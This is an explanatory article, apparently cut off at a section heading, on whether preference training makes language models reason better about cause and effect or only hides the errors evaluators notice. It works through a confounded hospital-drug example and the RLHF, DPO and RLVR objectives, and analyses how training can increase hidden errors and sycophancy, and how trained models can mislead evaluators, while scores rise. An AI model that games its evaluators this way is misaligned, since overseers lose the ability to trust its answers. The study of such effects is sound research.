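# Whether preference training improves causal reasoning in language models or only suppresses visible errors

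## Three kinds of causal question, and how chat models are trained

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, one word fragment at a time. Chat models begin as such predictors. Their developers then train them further on judgements of which of two answers is better, which is called preference training. The resulting models often sound more careful about cause and effect than the original predictors. They warn that correlation is not causation, mention confounding factors and qualify their conclusions. It is an open question whether preference training makes a model better at telling valid causal claims from invalid ones (the improvement account) or removes the errors that evaluators notice and leaves the underlying reasoning unchanged (the suppression account). The answer matters to anyone who asks a chat model whether a drug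 worked or whether a policy would work, because the careful tone may be all they can judge.

### The ladder of causation

Both accounts presuppose a standard for valid causal claims. The usual one goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels, the "ladder of causation". An association question is about what tends to occur together, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease, and observed frequencies are enough to answer it. An intervention question is about what would happen if someone set a variable to a value, such as "Will my headache go away if I take aspirin?" A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" These examples come from Pearl (2018), *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks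 from the Causal Revolution*, which pairs the three levels with seeing, doing and imagining.

Suppose a hospital keeps records on 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 with severe cases and 500 with mild ones. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The outcomes are as follows.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
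| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 310 of 500 (62%) |

Whether treated patients recover more often than untreated ones is an association question. The bottom row shows that they recover less often, 58% against 62%. This answer is correct: someone who knows only that a patient received the drug should expect a slightly worse outcome, because 400 of the 500 treated patients are severe cases. This quantity is written P(Y | X), the probability of recovery Y among patients whose observed treatment status is X.

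The hospital's managers will want to know something else, namely how many patients would recover if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and how many if they gave it to no one. That is an intervention question, and the notation for it is P(Y | do(X)). The do-operator has an exact meaning, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, spell out: take the process that normally sets X, here the doctors' habit of treating the sicker patients, replace it with a constant, and leave every other process as it was. Severity then has no influence on who gets the drug, so the people taking it have the same mix of severe and mild cases as the whole population. With Z for severity,

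$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Treating no one gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%. The 58% in the table averages the same two recovery rates as the 70%, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because four in five of the treated patients were severe cases. So the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 points, even though the rate was 4 points lower among patients who took it than among those who didn't.

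This calculation assumes that severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery, and we cannot check this from the records. Pearl analyses the same three-variable arrangement and notes that it has no testable implications; the result's correctness depends entirely on the assumption. If doctors were also more likely to treat patients with good care at home, the 70% would be too high, and the table would not show it.

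Confounding can bias a comparison in either direction. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, yet 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. Some patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and physicians mostly prescribe the drug when they see high blood pressure, so the drug goes largely to people who were likely to survive anyway. The usual caution that treated and untreated patients may differ applies both here and in the hospital example, but determining the treatment's effect in either case requires working out the direction and size of that difference.

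### A patient who recovered

Suppose a severe patient received the drug and recovered. Whether she would have recovered without it is a counterfactual question, and the table does little to answer it. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the hospital sees only one of them. There are therefore four types of patient, depending on whether they would recover with the drug and whether they would recover without it. The two right-hand columns below each describe 100 severe patients, and both fit the hospital's figures exactly.

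| Type of severe patient | Number if the drug never harms | Number if it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 30 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 20 | 50 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers neither way | 50 | 20 |

In both columns, 50 patients recover if all 100 take the drug and 30 recover if none does. A patient who took the drug and recovered must belong to one of the first two rows. In the left-hand column, where the drug harms no one, 30 of those 50 patients would have recovered without it, so the probability that such a patient would have recovered anyway is 60%. In the right-hand column none of them would have, so the probability is zero. Every value in between is also possible. A randomised trial on severe patients could not narrow this range, however large it was, because it would produce the same recovery rates of 50% and 30%.

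Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general limits. They work with the probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the treatment, given that both did in fact occur. When nothing confounds treatment and outcome, and with x for treatment and x′ for no treatment, the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

$$\frac{\max[0,\;P(y \mid x)-P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\;1-P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}$$

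For the severe patients, the lower limit is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.4 and the upper limit is 1. Her chance of recovering untreated is one minus this probability, so it lies between 0 and 60%. These bounds are sharp, meaning that the same data alone cannot narrow them. Assuming that the drug never harms, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, makes the lower limit of 0.4 the exact value.

The width of the gap depends on the figures. For a mild patient who took the drug and recovered, the same formula gives a chance of recovery without it of between 67% and 78%, because so many mild patients recover anyway that the two groups must overlap. Combining a trial with ordinary records can sometimes close the gap altogether. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the case looks weak.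 In the records, half the patients chose to take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Because non-users are half the population, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population, which is the same as the death rate without the drug in the trial. Everyone who would die without the drug must therefore have been a non-user, so every user who died would have lived without it. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers to produce this result, which is possible only when people's choices carry information that the trial lacks. Among the severe patients in the hospital, choice carries no such information, so the records add nothing to a trial.

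In general, data on groups show how often patients recover with the drug and how often they recover without it, but not how many would recover only if they took it. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) expresses this limit as a set of constraints for outcomes with more than two grades, such as full, partial or no recovery. For these outcomes, assuming that treatment never harms narrows the range of possible values for the probability of necessity but may not reduce it to a single number. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes the whole ladder in these terms, moving from the distribution of single potential outcomes to their joint distribution.

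Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which the recovery rate is 50% with or without treatment. In the first world, the treatment has no effect on anybody. In the second, it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. Experiments on groups could not distinguish these worlds, but a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first and lived without it in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge at one level of the ladder leaves questions at the next level open. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would be one of them with probability zero. Causal inference is still possible, but someone has to supply assumptions to move up a level.

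A test question for a language model can supply the causal assumptions needed to answer it. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that include the complete causal model, with every probability. They note that the levels then differ only in the steps that lead to the answer, since all the information is given. An association question requires working back from an observation to its likely causes. An intervention question requires fixing a variable and working forward. A counterfactual question requires both, first working back from what happened and then forward under the changed condition. The usual order of difficulty can even reverse, they add, because working back from an observation generally takes more calculation than fixing a variable. Other test questions deliberately omit an assumption, so the correct reply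 is that the answer can't be determined, and a model that hedges by habit would also get those right.

### From base model to imitation

*Causality for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), describes how developers train a chat model in stages: pretraining on general text, supervised fine-tuning on examples, and then alignment, which often uses human feedback. Pretraining alone produces the base model, which is trained to assign a high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in whatever text the developers have collected. That text contains sound causal arguments and bad ones, and a good predictor has to be able to continue both.

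Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the later stages in unusual detail for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which started from the base model GPT-3. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), hired labelers wrote the kind of answer the developers wanted, and the model learned to imitate it. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. Formally, with q for the prompt, a for the example answer and π for the probability that the model assigns, SFT maximises

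$$\log \pi(a \mid q) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it. This is the same arithmetic as in pretraining, applied to a small set of chosen texts. If the labelers' answers handle confounding correctly, the model has correct handling to imitate, along with the tone and the layout.

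### The reward model

Writing model answers is slow, and people can often rank answers that they would struggle to write. The next stage therefore collects comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and fitted a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(q, a). Its loss on a pair in which the labeler preferred answer $a_w$ to answer $a_l$ is

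$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q,a_w) - r(q,a_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The term inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $a_w$. Equal rewards correspond to an even chance, a gap of 1 to 73% and a gap of 2 to 88%. Only the gap matters; adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing.

An invented pair of answers shows what the formula includes and omits. The prompt contains the hospital's recovery rates for severe and mild patients, a statement that severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery, and the question of whether the drug helps. The first answer is: "We should treat these figures with caution. Doctors gave the drug mainly to sicker patients, and correlation does not imply causation. Without a randomised trial, nobody can say whether the drug helps." The second is: "Yes. It adds 20 points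 in both groups, so treating everyone would bring recovery to 70%, against 50% if no one took it."

The cautious answer is wrong. The prompt rules out every other confounder, so the comparison within each severity group gives the drug's effect, and no trial is needed. But the cautious answer mentions a real problem and sounds like something a good statistician would say. Readers who don't do the arithmetic can agree with it, and the blunt answer will sound rash to them.

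Whether labelers would see through the cautious answer depends on who they are and what they look for. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to spot harmful text. Pairs of labelers agreed on 73% of comparisons. Their instructions covered truthfulness, but during training helpfulness to the user came first when the two conflicted. Labelers also filled in a form for each answer, with fields for problems such as invented facts, sexual or violent content, and harmful advice. No field covered whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, so labelers could register that kind of error only in the ranking or the overall quality score.

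If 70 out of 100 labelers prefer a cautious but wrong answer to the correct one, the best-fitting reward gap is log(70/30), about 0.85, in favour of the wrong answer. If 70 had preferred the correct answer, the gap would be the same size in the other direction. The loss has no term for truth, so truth affects the reward only as far as the labelers perceive it and care about it.

### RLHF and the penalty for drift

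In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is the average over prompts and answers of

$$r(q,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{SFT}(a \mid q)}$$

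The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{SFT}$. If training has made an answer ten times likelier than it was after SFT, the penalty on that answer is β × log 10, or 2.3β. Averaged over the model's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. (For most of their models Ouyang and colleagues also mix in some ordinary next-token training, to preserve skills that RLHF would otherwise erode.)

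The penalty was already part of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A reward model is reliable, if at all, only on text like its training data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) therefore lists keeping the language model's output close to that data as one function of the penalty. Without the penalty, optimisation tends to find strange answers that score well but that no labeler would have liked. However, the penalty offers little protection against the cautious answer about the drug, a mistake that labelers share, because that answer is ordinary text, close to what the SFT model writes anyway.

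The objective has an exact optimum, which shows what happens to a preference on its way into the model:

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{SFT}(a \mid q)\; e^{\,r(q,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the SFT model gives the two answers about the drug equally often, and β is 0.5. A reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by e^(0.85/0.5), about 5.4, so of these two answers the trained model gives the wrong one 84% of the time, although only 70% of labelers preferred it. Smaller values of β strengthen this effect. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 in most PPO runs, and with the same reward gap the odds in favor of the wrong answer at the optimum would exceed twenty million to one. That figure needs some caution because a training run of limited length may not reach the optimum, and different reward models score on very different scales.

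The formula also multiplies the SFT model's probabilities, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. This is one reason to suspect that some apparent gains are elicitation, the use of an ability the model already had.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The derivation is short. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

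$$r(q,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid q)}{\pi_{ref}(a \mid q)} + \beta \log C(q)$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model, typically the SFT model, and C(q) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since C(q) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, it cancels when one takes the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Putting that difference into the pairwise loss of the reward model yields a loss for the language model itself:

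$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_w \mid q)}{\pi_{ref}(a_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_l \mid q)}{\pi_{ref}(a_l \mid q)}\right)$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the predicted preference is even. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Because only this relative change counts, the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas RLHF scores new answers that the model writes during training. Neither method checks whether the preferred answer is true. If the dataset marks the cautious answer about the drug as better, DPO makes that answer more likely relative to the correct one.

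### RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning and drops the preferences. The reward comes from a program that checks the answer, which suits mathematics, computer code and any causal question with a computable result. In the version that Lu and colleagues use, the model writes out its reasoning and then gives a probability distribution, and the reward is

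$$0.8\, r_{ans} + 0.2\, r_{format}$$

The answer part is 1 if the distribution is less than 0.01 from the correct one, after rounding to two decimals, and 0 otherwise. Distance here is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The format part gives half its credit if the program can find a distribution in the text and half if the distribution has the right number of entries.

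Under this rule, a model asked for the distribution of recovery if every patient takes the drug gets 1.0 for answering 70% recovered and 30% not. A model that confuses the intervention with the association and answers 58% and 42% is off by 0.12 and gets 0.2 for its formatting. The cautious answer gets nothing because it contains no distribution. But the rule checks only the final numbers, so a model that reaches 70% through faulty reasoning or luck gets the same reward as one that adjusts for severity properly.

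Checking also requires a single correct answer. For the severe patient who took the drug and recovered, the hospital's table is consistent with any answer from 0 to 60%, so a program could mark a reply only if the question stated that the drug never harms patients, or asked for the range. Lu and colleagues can compute one correct distribution even for counterfactuals, because every question in their data set specifies its causal model in full.

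## Improvement, elicitation, response bias and suppression: four explanations of a better score

Suppose a chat model answers more causal questions correctly after preference training than before. At least four changes could produce the higher score, and the example of the hospital's drug can illustrate each.

The model may have become better at telling valid causal claims from invalid ones. For example, it may have learned to compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group, which it could not do before. Training may instead have elicited an ability the model already had, as when the starting model makes that comparison in one attempt out of ten and the trained model makes it in nine out of ten. Users get better answers either way, but elicitation won't help with questions that the starting model never gets right.

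A shift in response bias can also raise the score. The model answers "no, that isn't causal" more often, to valid and invalid claims alike, and so does better on any test that consists mostly of invalid claims. Finally, training may have suppressed noticeable errors. The model no longer calls the drug harmful just because treated patients recover less often, an error that an evaluator who knows a little statistics would catch. But it still claims that nobody can judge the drug without a trial, even when the prompt rules out every other confounder, because evaluators don't penalize that error.

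One training run can have several of these effects at once, and the effects overlap. For example, asserting a causal link that doesn't exist (causal hallucination) is probably more conspicuous than missing a real one, so a model that answers "no" more often also makes fewer noticeable errors. Suppression can also happen without a change in response bias, as when a model keeps a wrong conclusion but gives a more convincing derivation for it. The score may rise even if causal reasoning gets worse during training.

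### Measuring discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates discrimination from response bias. It needs two numbers from a test. The hit rate H is the share of valid claims that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of invalid claims that it accepts. With z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1, discrimination d′ and the criterion c are

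$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

These formulas come from a simple model of the judge, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies to human recognition memory. Each item produces some evidence for "yes", which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d′/2 for valid claims and −d′/2 for invalid ones. The judge says yes whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion c, so H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c). Solving these two equations gives the definitions above. The judge tends to say yes when c is negative and no when it is positive.

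Here is an invented test with 200 valid and 800 invalid causal claims, which a model takes before and after preference training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims accepted | 187 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Invalid claims accepted | 553 of 800 | 127 of 800 |
| Correct answers | 434 of 1,000 (43%) | 773 of 1,000 (77%) |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| c | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Accuracy rises by 34 points only because the model rejects more claims, including half of the valid ones. It is no better at telling valid claims from invalid ones. A model that rejected every claim would score 80%. The size of the gain depends on the mix of claims. With 500 valid and 500 invalid claims, the same change would raise accuracy only from 62% to 67%. Accuracy could have risen even if discrimination had declined. If d′ had fallen to 0.8 while the criterion moved to 0.5, accuracy on the original test would still have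 risen to 74%.

Trivial changes can move a model's criterion. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), turning neutral A/B questions in English into yes/no questions increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Whether d′ stays constant when the criterion moves has to be tested, because it depends on the bell curves having equal width. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this with language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. On average, the criterion moved by 1.19, while d′ moved by 0.14 in no consistent direction. Small differences in d′ between two versions of a model therefore deserve little weight. A hit or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes z infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine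 collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common fix, which replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

A shift in bias alone cannot explain a higher d′, but either new ability or elicitation can. Telling these two apart requires evidence of what the starting model could already do. To get it, Laubrock fitted probes, which are simple classifiers, to the models' internal states. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. Yet the answers of one base model, Apertus, had a d′ of −0.88, meaning that it leaned towards "true" more for false statements than for true ones. After SFT, which trains a model to imitate example answers, d′ reached 4.54, the highest value the test could register, and it stayed there through the later stages, which included preference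 training. This is a clear case of elicitation, since the base model already had the information but its answers did not reflect it until SFT, which was enough to bring it out.

For judgements about who wrote a text, Laubrock found the opposite. d′ fell by an average of 0.34 from the base models to the final chat models, although the internal states still distinguished the texts well. Where he could test the training stages separately, SFT usually accounted for most of the change. Neither task involves causal reasoning, but the two results show that the same training process can improve answers to one kind of question and worsen answers to another.

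Suppression can also raise d′. If a test consists of familiar fallacies, a model that has learned to avoid only those fallacies will discriminate well on the test but no better than before on subtler cases. A single d′ for the whole test would hide this, so a test also needs errors that vary in how easily an evaluator could spot them.

### Deriving the optimum

The arguments for suppression and for improvement both turn on what the penalised objective of RLHF selects. The proof that its optimum is the starting model reweighted by exp(reward/β) takes only a few lines. For a single prompt q, the objective is

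$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid q)\, r(q,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid q) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{SFT}(a \mid q)}$$

Define the reweighted distribution and its normalising constant as

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{SFT}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(q,a)/\beta}}{C(q)}, \qquad C(q) = \sum_a \pi_{SFT}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(q,a)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives r(q, a) = β log[π*(a | q)/π_SFT(a | q)] + β log C(q). Substituting this for the reward in J cancels the starting model and leaves

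$$J(\pi) = \beta \log C(q) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid q) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi^*(a \mid q)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. Since C(q) does not depend on π, the objective is largest when π = π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the average over many prompts splits into a separate problem for each prompt. The result requires a fixed reward and a finite C(q). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) adds that the starting model must give every answer under consideration a nonzero probability.

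Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. On this reading, the evidence about an answer is how much evaluators are likely to approve of it.

### The argument for suppression

The argument starts from the premise that the reward depends only on the output, which is true of the reward model in RLHF and of the answer pairs in DPO. If the output includes written reasoning, evaluators can penalise a bad step that they see, but they never see the computation that produced the text. Training can still alter that computation because it changes the model's weights, so the premise does not imply that training changes only the output.

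The next premise, that evaluators miss some causal errors, is very likely true. InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another, and Korbak and colleagues list similar results from two other RLHF projects. In one, annotators agreed with one another in 68% of comparisons and with the researchers in 77%. In the other, annotators agreed with the researchers in 63%. We can't tell from these figures who was right, and none of them is specific to causal questions. Experiments on other subjects, described in a later section, show more directly that trained models can mislead evaluators.

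However, training favours a causal error only if the flawed answer has some other attraction, such as a confident tone or a reassuring caveat, that wins the comparison when evaluators miss the error. Random inattention weakens the training signal but does not reverse it. If evaluators spot the error 60% of the time and otherwise choose at random, they prefer the correct answer in 80% of comparisons, and the reward gap is log(80/20), about 1.39, in its favour. If they spot the error only 30% of the time and choose the flawed answer whenever they miss it, the gap is about 0.85 in favour of the flawed answer.

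The last premise is that training favours whatever passes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a precise version. They are interested in models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem covers any feature of an answer. Let g equal 1 for answers with a certain feature, say a hidden causal error, and 0 for all others. Then, in the notation used here,

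$$E_{\pi^*}[g] - E_{\pi_{SFT}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{SFT}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{C(q)}$$

At the optimum, the feature is more common than in the starting model exactly when the starting model's answers with the feature have a higher average exp(r/β) than its answers without it.

To illustrate what this means for hidden errors, suppose that on some prompt the starting model answers correctly 40% of the time, makes a noticeable error 40% of the time and makes a hidden error 20% of the time. The correct answer earns a reward of 1, the noticeable error earns 0, and β is 0.5. The last three columns give the optimum, in rounded percentages, for three possible hidden-error rewards.

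| Answer | Starting model | Hidden error earns 0.5 | Hidden error earns 1 | Hidden error earns 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 76% | 61% | 40% |
| Noticeable error | 40% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Hidden error | 20% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

If evaluators cannot tell hidden errors from correct answers, both earn a reward of 1. Training then raises accuracy from 40% to 61% and hidden errors from 20% to 31%, because both kinds of answer replace noticeable errors. Someone who discards every answer with a noticeable error gains nothing from the training, since two thirds of the remaining answers are correct both before and after it. If evaluators prefer hidden errors to correct answers, training nearly eliminates noticeable errors but leaves accuracy unchanged. If evaluators catch hidden errors often enough to push their reward below about 0.72, hidden errors become rarer.

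So the premises support the claim that preference training can make hidden errors more common while the score goes up. They don't establish that the underlying reasoning stays the same, which the suppression account also claims. That would require a further premise, that training changes how answers look more easily than how the model arrives at them. This may be true for some causal questions and false for others.

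### The argument for improvement

The same formula can also explain improvement. If evaluators recognise and prefer correct causal answers, those answers receive higher reward, and training strengthens whatever in the model produces them. Recognising a correct answer is often easier than finding one, so evaluators who couldn't have worked out the 70% recovery rate themselves may still be able to follow the calculation and approve of it. If the training prompts vary enough, reasoning correctly is the most dependable way to satisfy these evaluators.

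Much depends on that last condition, because accurate feedback can reward a shortcut as much as sound reasoning. Suppose nearly all the causal prompts in the training data describe confounded comparisons. A model that replies "correlation is not causation" to all of them will satisfy even an expert evaluator, but the same reply will be wrong for a randomised trial.

Laubrock's experiment shows how this can happen even with perfect labels. He fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correct judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news article. On new articles of the same kind, d′ was 4.28, against −0.30 for a model fine-tuned only on the conversations. The gain carried over to texts from a local newspaper (2.18) and to textbook summaries (1.39). On short chat messages, d′ was −0.58, worse than guessing, because the features that distinguish AI-written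 news articles don't distinguish AI-written chat messages in the same way. The experiment used imitation training on a non-causal task, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that a test of improved causal reasoning should include problems on which the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

### Elicitation and new ability

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) concludes that RLHF does not extend a base model's capabilities, since an answer with zero probability still has zero probability after reweighting.

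But the probability is hardly ever exactly zero, because a language model ordinarily gives every sequence of tokens some probability. Training can also raise a small probability enormously. With β at 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.69 over all other answers, which a two-to-one majority of labelers would produce, raises an answer's probability from one in a million to about one half. The practical obstacle is that RLHF scores only the answers the model writes during training, and a one-in-a-million answer will probably never turn up.

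The formula also doesn't specify the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, shows that β log(π/π_ref) can represent any reward of the relevant kind, up to a constant for each prompt. So for any target model with nonzero probabilities, even a flawless causal reasoner, we can write down a reward that makes that model the optimum. The fact that a trained model is a reweighted version of the starting model therefore doesn't limit what it can do.

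The derivation also treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other. This is why Shapira and colleagues call it an idealised problem. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and Korbak and colleagues note that those weights may be unable to represent the exact optimum. Training on tens of thousands of prompts changes the answers to millions of others for which nobody computed a reward. Suppose a model occasionally answers each of several thousand causal prompts correctly, through a different lucky association each time. If the weight change that makes all these correct answers more likely happens to implement adjustment for a confounder, the model will adjust correctly on new prompts too. Training would then have given the model a general procedure it lacked, even though each correct answer already had some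 probability.

Experiments on this question have mostly used RLVR on mathematics or computer code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models stayed within the reasoning ability of their base models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, although a single attempt succeeded only 23.5% of the time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a counterexample, a family of problems that the starting model never fully solved in 128 attempts but solved completely after training in stages. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that, in such cases, training perfects steps the base model can already take until it can chain them into solutions it never produced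 before. Counterfactual questions would be natural candidates for this kind of improvement, since they combine working backward and working forward. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), finds the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behaviour appears mainly on tasks near the edge of what the base model can do.

Many causal benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, which makes repeated sampling a poor test of whether a model could already answer them before preference training. A model that guesses yes or no with equal probability has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten samples.

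### Can comparisons favour robust reasoning?

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that comparisons can misdirect training even when evaluators make no mistakes, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much.

They picture a language model as a fixed set of strategies from pretraining, which they call circuits, and a routing mechanism that assigns each question to a strategy. In this picture, further training can change only the routing. There are far more possible questions than strategies or internal representations, so the model cannot match every question to its best strategy.

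In their smallest example, the model cannot tell three questions apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The table below keeps that structure but uses a causal setting and invented numbers. Two of the questions come from randomised trials and one from confounded records. Each entry rates an answer's value to the user from 0 to 10.

| Strategy | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Confounded records | Total |
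|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the raw rates | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Check for confounders, then calculate | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 |
| Always blame confounding | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Checking for confounders has the highest total across the questions but never ranks first on any single one. It loses a little on the trials, where the check is unnecessary and lengthens the answer, and gains a lot on the confounded records. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point for every rival it beats on a ballot. If each question is a ballot, comparing raw rates gets 4 points, checking gets 3 and blaming confounding gets 2. Training therefore settles on comparing raw rates, even though every individual preference was accurate.

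Zhao and colleagues generalise this to any pretrained model and any method that learns from comparisons alone. For each combination of model and method, there is a measure of value on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even when labelers supply unlimited, noiseless comparisons on demand during training. It is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether the value of causal answers resembles that measure.

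The result also depends on its assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assume, based on other studies, that training only changes which of a fixed set of strategies the model uses for each question, which is the elicitation view. They also assume that the labels contain no noise, but noise can help. If labelers choose the better answer more consistently when its advantage is larger, and do so exactly as the standard reward model predicts, the size of the advantage can be inferred from how often they choose it, and training can again reach the optimum. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real disagreement between labelers is this informative, and they prove that the problem returns under a slightly different noise model.

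They also tested whether evaluators dislike robust reasoning. For 50 questions, mostly in mathematics and logic, they paired two correct answers, one in which the model rechecked its steps and one in which it didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model used in place of human evaluators, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both with OpenAI's labeling instructions and when simply asked for the better response. Since both answers were always correct, the experiment measured only the penalty for rechecking. Real preference data will also include pairs in which only the rechecked answer is right, and those pairs favor rechecking.

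Under this argument, preference training could make causal reasoning worse by discouraging a check that most prompts don't need. Zhao and colleagues suggest fixing this by telling labelers to reward such checks explicitly, or by adding a small number of numerical ratings to the comparisons. In the table, ratings would show that one answer loses 1 point (9 instead of 10) and another loses 8 (0 instead of 8).

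## Event causality in OpenAI's early models and in a small model trained with human feedback

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, tested four OpenAI models on causal questions and reported accuracy separately for causal and non-causal pairs, which is enough to calculate d′ and the criterion. They concluded that the models have serious causal hallucination and suggested RLHF as one of the reasons. The four models are now several generations old, but the paper also compares a small open model before and after RLHF on public data, which bears directly on the effects of preference training.

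### The questions and the models

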